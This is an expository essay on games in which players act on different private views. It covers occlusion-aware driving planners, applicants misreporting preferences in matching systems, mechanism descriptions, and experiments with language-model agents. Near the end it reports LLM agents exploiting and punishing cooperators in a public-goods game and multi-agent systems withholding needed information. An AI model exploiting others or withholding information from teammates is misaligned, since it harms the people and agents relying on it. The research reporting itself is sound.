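The same calculation applies to a turning driver who realises that the van may be hiding a car. If a car comes by once a minute on average and the turn blocks its lane for three seconds, a driver who turns blind has about a 5 per cent chance of meeting one, which is far too high. Yet a driver who makes ten such turns has a 60 per cent chance of never meeting a car, and may conclude that the turns are safe.

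### Building the games from lines of sight

Some automated cars are designed to use a strategic planner, a program that treats nearby road users as players in a game and chooses the car's path by solving that game. Most of these planners assume that every driver is aware of every other. Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2021), in *I Know You Can't See Me*, search for scenes in which that assumption leads to a crash. They concentrate on views blocked by other vehicles because vehicles, unlike buildings, can't be mapped in advance. They cite a US survey that attributed 7.8 per cent of intersection collisions to drivers who wrongly decided to turn with an obstructed view.

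Their method uses a function *O*(*i*, *j*, *k*), which equals 1 if vehicle *j* hides vehicle *k* from vehicle *i*, and 0 otherwise. To build *i*'s private game, they take the full list of vehicles and delete those hidden from *i*. In one example, car 1 follows another vehicle through a left turn, and that vehicle hides car 1 and the oncoming car 2 from each other.

| Driver | Other players in the private game | Choice that leads to a crash |
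| --- | --- | --- |
| Car 1 | The turning vehicle | Follow it across the junction |
| Car 2 | The turning vehicle | Speed up, expecting it to clear the junction in time |

The automated car under test is the only one that allows for blocked views, so it can build the other drivers' games as well as its own (a level-2 hypergame). The players choose among paths for the next six seconds, and their payoffs depend on how close the vehicles come and how far each one gets. Kahn and colleagues use Nash equilibrium to predict manoeuvres, such as turning or waiting. They then measure the risk from blocked views by comparing two gaps:

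Risk = smallest gap if everyone could see everyone − smallest gap if each driver acts on their own private game

If the first gap is 6 metres and the second is 0, the risk is 6. The measure isolates the effect of the blocked view, so it is useful for finding causes, but it can mislead when used to rank danger. A gap that shrinks from 20 metres to 10 scores higher than one that shrinks from 1 metre to 0, although only the second is a crash.

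The traffic data came from the Waterloo Multi-Agent database, which covers more than 3,500 vehicles at a busy Canadian intersection. Kahn and colleagues picked out left turns across oncoming traffic and right turns without a protecting signal. They then tried adding an imaginary vehicle at regular intervals along the lanes, clear of the real ones and with a speed drawn from the recorded traffic. If the new vehicle blocked someone's view, they kept the scene and solved the private games. They discarded a crash if the view cleared immediately and an emergency manoeuvre could prevent it.

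| | Recorded traffic alone | With added vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes with a blocked view | 1,534 | 105,914 |
| Scenes that lead to a crash | 2 | 80 |

The number of crash scenes rose fortyfold, which the paper reports as a gain of 4,000 per cent. But the share of blocked-view scenes that led to a crash fell from about 1 in 770 to 1 in 1,320, so the gain came from testing more scenes. A computer can produce 100,000 scenes quickly, whereas a camera at the intersection would take a very long time to record that many.

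In 69 of the 80 crashes, a driver followed another vehicle into a left turn without being able to see the oncoming lane. The drivers who collided first saw each other an average of 1.65 seconds before impact. Drivers take about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to react, which leaves at most 0.35 seconds for braking. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, would slow a car by only about 10 km/h in that time.

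The 80 scenes show how such crashes can happen but not how often they do. The imaginary vehicles were spaced evenly, regardless of where real traffic often stops. The simulated drivers also ignored whatever they couldn't see, while many real drivers would hesitate behind a van.

### Treating the hidden road user as a pursuer

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) assumes that a hidden road user can see everything and may be trying to hit the car, rather than trying to predict what a hidden driver believes. An unsuspecting driver could accidentally make any move that a deliberate pursuer would make, so a plan that is safe against the pursuer is also safe against a driver who is mistaken about the game, whatever the mistake.

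At each point along a planned path, the car compares two sets of positions and speeds. The first contains all those that a road user could have reached by then without being seen. The second, called the danger zone, contains those from which a road user trying to hit the car could force a crash even after the car had spotted it. Zhang and Fisac prove that the car can stay safe if and only if it has a path that avoids known obstacles and on which the two sets never overlap.

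Earlier worst-case planners kept the car away from everywhere a hidden road user might go. That area grows quickly, since a hidden car travelling at up to 15 metres per second could be anywhere along 45 metres of road after three seconds. Zhang and Fisac's planner can enter some of this area because it accounts for the car's ability to react once a hidden road user comes into view.

They compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. At a T-junction partly hidden by parked trucks, the older method stopped the car before the junction and never let it continue. The new planner slowed down, then either drove through or stopped for a crossing car, depending on when that car came into view. When stuck behind a slow truck, the new planner dropped back to see more of the oncoming lane before pulling out. If an oncoming car appeared early, it gave up overtaking and returned to its lane. The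 older method stayed behind the truck.

| | Kahn and colleagues | Zhang and Fisac |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Testing a planner before it goes on the road | Choosing a path while driving |
| Assumption about other drivers | They act sensibly on what they can see and ignore the rest | A hidden one may do anything within set limits on speed and acceleration |
| Guarantee | None, since the search can miss crashes | No collision with a hidden road user if the assumptions hold |
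| Effect on caution | Depends on what designers change after seeing the crashes | The car slows until it can see enough, but less than under older worst-case methods |

The guarantee also requires that the car perfectly detect everything in view and know a safe state it can retreat to, such as a stop in its own lane. The planner works out a strategy against only one hidden pursuer at a time, and must avoid the whole area that any others could reach. The guarantee does not cover a motorcyclist who exceeds the assumed top speed.

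In the left-turn example, an oncoming driver who weighs outcomes by their probability ignores a risk below 1 per cent, while a worst-case planner responds to any risk that is possible under the assumed limits. Worst-case planning causes delays but, unlike the first approach, doesn't require a trustworthy estimate of the probability.

### Reducing the delay

In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) try to keep the worst-case guarantee without driving as if the worst were about to happen. Their planner considers only paths from which the car could still escape if something emerged, and chooses the one that is best if nothing does. They cite three collisions of driverless Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV had hidden the other road user.

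They simulated a car with a target speed of 15 metres per second driving over a crest, where it can see only 15 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it would need 25.5 metres to stop from that speed. To stop within 15 metres, it must slow to about 11.3 metres per second.

Nyberg and colleagues tested three versions of the planner. The version that ignored hidden road users couldn't stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. Adding a safety filter, which overrides unsafe plans, prevented the crash, but the car braked hard even when the road was empty and then sped up again. The full planner slowed down early and smoothly. The simulation had a single lane and perfect sensors, and the guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey the traffic rules the planner assumes.

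A planner can also lose track of a road user it has already seen. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows an existing learned planner dropping a road user from its representation of the scene as soon as a vehicle hides them, then planning a path that crosses theirs. The paper's own system keeps a hypothesis about where the hidden road user is and leaves more room.

Other researchers estimate the risk instead of assuming the worst. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) runs many simulated trips from the same position and speed, with the car braking hard whenever it sees a pedestrian, and counts how many end safely. This is slow when crashes are rare. If 300 independent trips all ended safely, that would be just enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below 1 per cent. The estimate also depends on how realistic the simulated pedestrians are.

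#### Combining the search with worst-case planning

In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) search for the hidden vehicle that would do the most damage after the car has made its best response. They first rule out any hidden vehicle that could only have reached its present position by crossing road the car had already seen to be empty. Checking 20 past frames instead of one removed an average of 18 per cent of the candidate positions, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent across the eight recorded scenes.

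In six scenes, the search found a hidden vehicle that would hit the car if the car kept to its plan. The car could avoid all six collisions by changing its plan, though it would make slower progress or give a less comfortable ride. If the search had stopped at the first collision, these scenes would have looked more dangerous than they were. Tan and colleagues found no such vehicle in the other two scenes, but there may still be one because their search covers a limited number of paths.

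### Seeing the car but misjudging it

Agents can see each other clearly and still play different games. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models a human driver who can see three automated cars but has only a rough idea of their priorities. The driver recognizes, for instance, that a car favors comfort, and assumes that it weighs comfort against speed as a typical car of that kind would. The automated cars estimate the driver's priorities from the path the driver takes, predict what the driver will do in this simplified version of the game, and plan around it.

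In simulated lane changes, the automated cars completed the manoeuvre safely every time with this method. Without it, their success rate over 1,000 runs was low, even when their estimate of the driver's priorities was nearly right. Chen and colleagues say this was because the cars did not recognise that the driver was playing a different game. But the test favoured the method, because the simulated driver followed the same model that the cars used to predict it, and the cars already knew where the driver was heading.

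A driver's actions can also reveal what they have seen. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026, *In View or Out of View?*) have robots use Bayes' rule to estimate a person's field of view from the person's actions. They warn that a robot may misread a person's intention if it ignores the limits of that person's view.

The oncoming driver in the left-turn example could reason in the same way. Suppose they first put the chance that the turner can't see them at 0.5 per cent, which is low enough to proceed. The turner's car then rolls forward. If 90 per cent of turners who can't see the oncoming car do this, and only 5 per cent of those who can, the chance of being unseen rises to 0.0045/(0.0045 + 0.04975), or about 8 per cent, which is high enough that the oncoming driver should slow down.

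### Applying the search to other systems

The same search can work wherever people or machines act on partial information. Consider a power company whose control room can see only the repair crews that have signed in. One crew's sign-in fails to go through, and the crew starts work, assuming that the control room knows about it. The control room sees no crew and switches the line on. An analyst could look for cases like this as follows:

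1. List everyone who can act, and what each of them can observe when they choose.
2. Write each private game by leaving out what that player can't observe, and find the player's best action in it.
3. Combine these actions in the true game and keep the combinations that do harm.
4. Check whether anyone would notice the problem in time to prevent the harm.
5. Rank the remaining cases by the harm multiplied by how often the situation arises.

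A mismatch that causes 1,000 units of harm and arises once in 10,000 shifts causes 0.1 units per shift on average, twice as much as one that causes 1 unit and arises once in 20 shifts. Ranking mismatches this way requires real frequencies, which a generated set of scenes can't supply. If the harm is severe and nobody knows the frequency, a worst-case precaution is safer. For example, the crew can connect the line to earth before touching it, which protects them whatever the control room believes.

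Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, used recorded traffic from Chinese intersections and Waymo's road data to measure how often road users are exposed to others who can't see them. For each moment that one road user is hidden from another, they calculate a risk of *k*Δ*v*/*d*², capped at 1, where Δ*v* is the difference in velocity, *d* is the distance between them, and *k* is larger for dangerous configurations such as side-on approaches. They add this risk up over time, so a second at a risk of 0.1 counts as much as a tenth of a second at the maximum. At intersections, the highest scores came mainly from unprotected left turns, which also dominated the generated crashes. The values of *k* are partly a matter of judgement, and Wang and colleagues didn't check the scores against crash records.

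They also set the risk to zero whenever the other road user has a clear view, assuming that anyone who can see a hazard will avoid it. The lane changes simulated by Chen and colleagues show why this assumption can fail. A map of who can see what leaves out mistakes in how people interpret what they see. A driver may look straight at a motorcycle and misjudge its speed, or take a flash of headlights to mean "go ahead" when the other driver meant "watch out". In the power company, the control room might see the crew on its board and believe they are working on a different line.

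Interviews after near misses can find some of these cases. The interviewer should ask what the driver saw, and then what they expected the other road user to do. If the driver saw a motorcycle but expected it to stop, a better view of the road would not have helped.

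## Designing rules and messages that participants understand as intended

People can see everyone involved in an interaction and still misunderstand its rules. The organiser of an auction, an admissions system or an experiment chooses both the rules and the words that describe them. If participants play a different game from the intended one, the organiser can change the rules to make the right choice easier to see, explain the same rules better, or let participants compare their views.

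### A game in which zero can't lose

In the guessing game, where the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins, a guess of 0 beats any higher guess and ties with another 0 if there are only two players. The average is halfway between the two guesses, and two-thirds of the average is below that halfway point, so the target is closer to the lower guess. If one player guesses 0 and the other guesses 50, the average is 25 and the target is about 16.7, which is 16.7 away from 0 and 33.3 away from 50.

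Game theorists call a guess of 0 weakly dominant against a single opponent, meaning that it never does worse than any other guess and sometimes does better. A guess of 33 also beats 50, so it does as well as 0 against some opponents. But no belief about a single opponent makes 33 better than 0, though beliefs about a larger group can.

Many people still guess higher numbers, which some researchers took as evidence that people can't reason strategically. In *The control of game form recognition in experiments* (2008), Chou, McConnell and colleagues blame the way experimenters present the game. They tested whether people recognised the game form, meaning the relationships between choices, outcomes and payoffs, under several presentations. Some people didn't recognise it in the abstract version, but people chose the dominant action when the researchers turned the game into a simple equivalent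 in a familiar setting.

An equivalent game can be easier because its rules state something the player would otherwise have to work out. For example, "the lower number wins" picks the same winner as the two-thirds rule, but players don't have to work out that the lower number wins. The result shows that a high guess under the two-thirds rule is poor evidence of irrationality, because the same kind of person takes a sure win once they can see it. But since the easier version removes that reasoning, the result doesn't show that people could have solved the original with more effort.

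An experimenter can check whether participants understand the rule by asking who wins if the guesses are 20 and 60. A participant who answers "60" is playing a different private game, while one who answers "20" and then guesses 33 knows the rule but hasn't worked out what it implies.

In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had people play 16 games with different payoff settings and recorded which settings they looked up. Many subjects' searches and choices showed that they understood the games and wanted to earn as much as possible, but had too simple a model of what the other player would do, so a clearer statement of the rules would not have helped them much.

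### Why an honest ranking is safe

Outside the laboratory, the best-studied case is the matching of applicants to schools and jobs. Many systems use a procedure called deferred acceptance, in which applicants and programs each submit a ranking and a computer uses the rankings to match them. Every applicant first applies to their top choice. Each program provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. A program can drop someone it was keeping if an applicant it ranks higher applies later. Places become final only when no rejected applicant has a choice left to try.

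Suppose North and South have one place each. Ana and Ben both prefer North, and Cal prefers South. North ranks Ben first, Ana second and Cal third, while South ranks Ana first, Cal second and Ben third. In the first round, North keeps Ben and rejects Ana, and South keeps Cal. Ana then applies to South, which drops Cal to take her, so she has lost nothing by trying North first.

Under another procedure, the Boston mechanism, places become final after each round. South would have given its place to Cal in the first round, and Ana would have ended up with nothing. Anyone with Ana's prospects would do better to rank South first under those rules. An applicant who ranks an attainable program first in deferred acceptance may therefore be choosing sensibly in a private game, where they believe the Boston rules apply.

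Economists call a procedure strategy-proof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants when they make the proposals, as in this example. Organisers value this partly for fairness, because people who are good at gaming a system should have no advantage over people who say what they want.

### How many applicants misreport anyway

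In the United States, graduating medical students get hospital training posts, called residencies, through a version of deferred acceptance. The organisers adjusted it for the medical market, so ranking programmes truthfully is not guaranteed to be an applicant's best strategy, but simulations suggested that at most nine of more than 20,000 applicants a year could gain by misreporting. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools in 2012, just after they had submitted their rankings.

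Of these students, 17 per cent said that their ranking didn't match their true preferences. Only 5 per cent gave strategic reasons, and another 11 per cent gave other reasons, often a partner's needs or a location. Those 11 per cent may have ranked the programs in the order they wanted and taken "preferences" to mean their opinion of the programs alone, so 5 per cent is the safer estimate of misunderstanding from this survey.

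In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a paid matching task rather than relying on what students said about themselves. The students did the task within days of the real match and were told that it used the same procedure. Five imaginary programs paid between $7.50 and $50, so anyone who wanted money should have ranked them from highest to lowest. Every program had some chance of accepting every student, so any other ranking lowered a student's expected pay.

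In this task, 23.3 per cent of the students misreported. Most of them put programs in the wrong order, and the rest left some out. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, against $22.80 for the others. Part of that gap came from test scores, which the researchers assigned at random, because students with low scores both earned less and misreported more. Distrust of the organisers explains little of the misreporting, since 97.3 per cent of students trusted them to run the real match honestly.

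Students who expected to get their first choice in the real match were less likely to rank honestly in the task (75.1 per cent against 80.1 per cent). This also fits the idea that some students had the Boston rules in mind. Some of those who expected their first choice may have done so because they had ranked an attainable program first.

#### Applicants who turned down money

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2016), in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found a way to detect misreporting in a real match in Israel. Some graduate programs in psychology let applicants rank the same place with and without a scholarship as separate options. The scholarship was prestigious and had no strings attached, and only the match administration and researchers saw the rankings, so almost nobody should have preferred the unfunded version.

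Of 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included such an unfunded place, 137 (19.5 per cent) put it above the funded one or left the funded one out. The organisers had advised honesty in every email and letter, and a pop-up warned applicants who ranked only one version. Misreporting of all kinds was probably more common than this, because researchers cannot detect some dishonest lists, such as those that omit a favourite program.

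Hassidim and colleagues later telephoned applicants, including 53 who had misreported in this way. Only 29 of the 53 said they had done so, which suggests that surveys like the one in the United States also miss some misreporting. Most of those who gave a reason said that they had little chance of a scholarship or that they wanted to improve their chances of admission. Hassidim and colleagues attribute the behaviour to misconceptions about the game form. The admission explanation supports them, since asking for a scholarship could not have lowered anyone's chances of admission. The scholarship explanation is harder to interpret, because applicants who know that an option is out of reach may leave it out even if they understand the rules.

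### Misreports that cost nothing

*Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023) compares the Israeli results with studies that looked for the same mistake in college admissions in Hungary and Australia. The last column below shows how many of the misreporting applicants would have received a different place if they alone had corrected their list. It gives a range because nobody knows how high these applicants would have ranked the funded place.

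| Admissions system | Applicants who could make the mistake | Made it | Would have got a different place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary, colleges | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 4–9% |
| Australia, colleges | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 1–20% |
| Israel, graduate psychology | 672 | 130 (19%) | 2–8% |

The Israeli total is lower here because it leaves out the first list of people who applied in both years. Between 3 and 10 of the 130 lost a scholarship.

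Artemov and colleagues also prove that, in a large enough market and under certain conditions, nearly everyone can submit a dishonest list and the result will still be close to what honest lists would produce. The proof assumes that each applicant comes close to the best result they could get, so it covers people who skip programs they have almost no chance of entering. It is less reassuring about the American students in the paid task, whose misreports lowered their expected pay.

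Even harmless misreports can mislead an organiser who uses the lists to learn what people want. Suppose a reform gives poorer students access to selective schools they couldn't get into before. Many of them will have left those schools off their old lists, so the lists make it look as if they don't want to go. In a simulation by Artemov and colleagues, predicting a reform's effects from applicants' old lists gave the wrong placement for 40 per cent of them. A method that inferred preferences only from the schools each applicant could have entered was wrong for 4.5 per cent.

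### Misreports that may be deliberate

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) suggest in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* that some people who misreport may understand the rules and leave out long shots to avoid disappointment.

Suppose an applicant is sure of a place worth $25 and has a 10 per cent chance of one worth $50. Ranking the better place first raises the expected value to $27.50. The applicant has a 90 per cent chance of ending up $2.50 below that expectation and a 10 per cent chance of ending up $22.50 above it. If each dollar above the expectation adds a dollar's worth of pleasure and each dollar below it hurts three times as much, the average effect of pleasure and disappointment is 0.1 × 22.50 − 3 × 0.9 × 2.50 = −$4.50. That outweighs the $2.50 gain, so the applicant is better off leaving the $50 place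 out. With a 60 per cent chance of the $50 place, the gain is $15 and the average effect is −$12, so an honest ranking is better.

This applicant has read the rules correctly. The organiser's version of the game is the incomplete one, because its payoffs leave out disappointment.

The theory fits the finding that people with poor prospects misreport more. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed laboratory data from a game in which four people ranked four cash prizes. Each person, in order of a random priority score, then received the remaining prize they had ranked highest. People ranked the prizes incorrectly 29 per cent of the time, and the same person was about 37 percentage points more likely to do so with the lowest score than with the highest. Dreyfuss and colleagues reanalysed data from this kind of game and found that preferences with loss aversion fitted the choices better than preferences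 without it.

However, someone with a low priority also loses less by being careless, so the pattern could reflect carelessness rather than a wish to avoid disappointment. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested the disappointment explanation more directly by asking a random half of their students, before they submitted a ranking, to name the program they expected to get. This made no detectable difference, although naming a program may do little to change how much it would hurt not to get it. An organiser could learn more by explaining why it is safe to rank honestly and then letting people revise their lists. People who had misread the rules would probably change their lists, while those who wanted to avoid disappointment would probably not.

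*Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, a review, says it is clearly established that basic mistakes occur in such systems, but that most researchers in the field don't yet treat them as central to their work. The American students' results and the Israeli applicants' explanations make it likely that misunderstanding is a large part of the problem, but neither shows exactly how large.

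### Rules whose safety is visible at each step

One remedy is to change the procedure so that people don't need to imagine what others might do. The economist Shengwu Li calls a procedure obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where honesty and an alternative strategy first lead to different actions, the worst possible outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible outcome of the alternative.

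In a sealed-bid second-price auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $50 to you. Bidding $60 instead of $50 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between the two, and then you pay more than the item is worth. Bidding $50 is therefore safe, but you have to compare the bids case by case to see it. Under Li's test, the honest bid is obviously safe only if its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of bidding $60. It fails this test because you could bid $50 and get nothing, whereas a $60 bid could win the item almost free if nobody else wants it.

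In a clock auction, the price rises steadily and people drop out until one bidder is left, who pays the price at that moment. Suppose the item is worth $50 to you. At $40, dropping out gets you nothing, and staying in can't leave you worse off, because you can still drop out at $50. Above $50, staying in gets you nothing at best, and you may overpay. You can see the right choice at every price without thinking about the other bidders. Rees-Jones reports that people in Li's laboratory experiments chose more honestly under procedures with this property.

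The game with four prizes also has an obvious version. People take turns in order of priority, picking from the remaining prizes instead of submitting lists.

This remedy isn't always available. Admissions systems usually aim for a stable match, in which no applicant and program would both prefer each other to what they got. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that, in general, no procedure can both guarantee a stable match and be obviously strategy-proof for applicants. Step-by-step procedures also require everyone to be available when their turn comes, which is much harder to arrange for 30,000 medical students than for four people in a laboratory.

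### Better descriptions, advice and checks

If the procedure has to stay as it is, the organiser can describe it differently. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) proposes a two-step description that makes it easy for each applicant to see that ranking programs honestly is safe. The computer first uses everyone else's information to work out the menu of programs the applicant could get. It then gives the applicant whichever program on the menu they ranked highest.

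In the example with North and South, Ana's menu contains only South, because North will keep Ben whatever Ana writes. Her ranking has no effect on the menu. The computer uses it only to choose a program from the menu, so a false ranking can get her a worse program but never a better one. The usual description uses rounds of applications and rejections, which lead to the same result but make this harder to see. Someone could follow every round correctly and still think that a rejection from North hurt Ana's chances at South.

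*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which different descriptions had only small average effects on what people did. But participants whose understanding of strategy-proofness was above a certain threshold ranked honestly at very high rates. A description may therefore improve many people's understanding, but not enough to change what they do. People who understand more may also be more careful in general, so raising others above the threshold might not make them rank as honestly.

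#### Telling people what to do

Organisers can also advise people to be honest. People who trust the source can follow this advice without understanding the reasons for it. Rees-Jones describes an experiment by Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov on a related matching procedure, in which advice without an explanation produced substantially more honest rankings than a detailed explanation without advice.

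Among the American students, those who had taken advice from the official match website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank honestly, or 10 points after allowing for their other characteristics. But the advice wasn't randomly assigned, and students who read official guidance may be more careful anyway. Advice alone isn't enough, since almost a fifth of the relevant lists in the Israeli match contained an obvious misreport despite repeated advice.

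#### Checking what people have understood

An organiser can test people's understanding before they choose, but the evidence on such checks is limited. In *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), combinations of methods for reinforcing the instructions eliminated up to half of the choices that did not maximise subjects' earnings, compared with standard instructions alone. Improving the content of the instructions had a similar effect. At least half of these choices remained, and the thesis describes them as a possible source of noise in experiments generally.

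How useful a check is depends on its questions. After the 2014 match in Israel, applicants answered a survey question about whether there had been a strategic advantage in ranking programs where one had a better chance. The question mentioned that the organisers had said there wasn't, yet 18 per cent answered yes. Another 21 per cent answered no but couldn't say why. This second group would have passed a yes-or-no quiz, but someone who only remembers the official answer may abandon it when a friend suggests a clever trick. A better quiz would give applicants a small example like Ana's and have them work out what she would get if she ranked South first and if she ranked North first, which is South in both cases.

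### Letting participants compare their views

Participants could also correct one another, but only if some of them already understand the rules. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found no benefit from other students' advice among the medical students after controlling for other characteristics. Rees-Jones also cites an experiment in which passing advice from one group of participants to the next made honest rankings less common over time. This isn't surprising, since a student who ranks a safe program first and gets it never sees what an honest list would have brought, and will probably recommend doing the same.

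Conversation is more useful when people understand the rules but don't know what the others will do. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested this with four language models in a stag hunt. Hare hunters always got 3 points. Stag hunters got 10 each if all four hunted stag, and nothing otherwise. Hunting stag was therefore the better choice only if a player thought there was more than a 30 per cent chance that all three others would do the same. If the others chose independently, each would have to be about 67 per cent likely to hunt stag.

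In one condition, each model could send the group a single word before choosing. Game theorists call this kind of non-binding message cheap talk.

| Group | Hunted stag without a message | Hunted stag with a message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same model families | 52.2% | 100% |

The main experiment used models such as Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern. These models are all old now, and newer ones may need less help. The instructions also differed in the stated length of the game. The printed prompt for the silent condition gave it as ten rounds, although the game lasted three, while the prompts with messages gave no number. The models in the silent condition therefore had a mistaken view of the game, but this seems unlikely to explain a difference of almost 97 points.

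The game was also unusually favourable to talk, because a hare hunter got 3 whatever the others did, so nobody could gain by saying "stag" and then hunting hare. In the two hunters' original game, a hare hunter gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 otherwise, so even a player who plans to hunt hare has a reason to say "stag".

A message about plans may not correct a mistake about payoffs. In the misread stag hunt, B thinks hunting hare alone brings 7, so hearing A say "stag" would make B surer of getting the 7. The hunters would have to compare their payoff tables to find the error. If both had the same wrong 7 in their tables, comparing them would strengthen the mistake.

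### When talking makes things worse

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a game where the players' interests conflict. Four models each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and could contribute any number to a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so players got back only 0.4 tokens for each token they contributed. After each round, players could spend a token to take three from someone else.

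Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Without punishment, the larger contributions would have raised the average payoff from about 258 tokens to 285, so punishment reduced it by about 74 tokens without messages and 157 with them. The players would have earned more, 200 tokens each, if nobody had contributed or punished. Madmoun and Lahlou say that models that signalled a willingness to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

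When the experimenters raised the multiplier to 4, a contributed token came back to its giver in full and also brought one token to each of the others. Players no longer lost anything by contributing, and with messages the models contributed everything. The paper calls the result optimal, but the average payoff it reports, 480, is hard to explain, since ten rounds of full contributions should bring each player 800.

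These results suggest that an organiser should fix the incentives before adding a channel for messages. Otherwise the channel may mainly help people mislead one another. In the American residency match, 3 per cent of the students surveyed said a program had offered to rank them higher if they ranked it highly. The organisers forbid such offers, and an applicant who accepts one may give up a better place for a promise that nobody can enforce.

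#### Lessons from the wrong game

A well-meant message can also give participants a mistaken view of the game. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments, models played shorter games, including a three-round prisoner's dilemma, before the ten-round game with a 1.6 multiplier and punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson about what had happened, and the experimenters added it to the next prompt. Models that went through this training earned an average of 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 for models that did not.

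The harm seems to have come from the lessons rather than the practice. Models that played the same sequence but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1. The written reasoning supports this. In 62 per cent of the samples from the first group, a model carried over the expectation that others would betray it, compared with fewer than 5 per cent in the group with bland advice. The lessons may have been accurate about the short games, but they would have been safer if each had stated the number of rounds and the payoffs it applied to, so that a model could notice when these changed.

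#### When nobody asks

Teams of language models also fail because agents don't send necessary messages. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists several kinds of team failure, including withholding information another agent needs and not asking for clarification when an instruction is unclear.

Asking a question often takes much less time than recovering from a wrong guess. If a question takes two minutes and a wrong guess wastes an hour, an agent should ask whenever it sees more than about a 3 per cent chance of having misunderstood. But an agent can apply this rule only if it has thought of a second interpretation. An agent told to delete the old backups may never consider that "old" could mean something other than last year's, so a rule to ask when in doubt won't prompt it to ask.

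A safer rule is to require every agent to state its understanding before it acts, including who else is affected, what it is about to do and what it is trying to achieve. Another agent or a person can then compare this with the intended game. Silence should not count as agreement, because the message may never have arrived. The repair crew whose sign-in failed would have been safe if it had been told to wait until the control room read back the name of the line the crew was about to work on.
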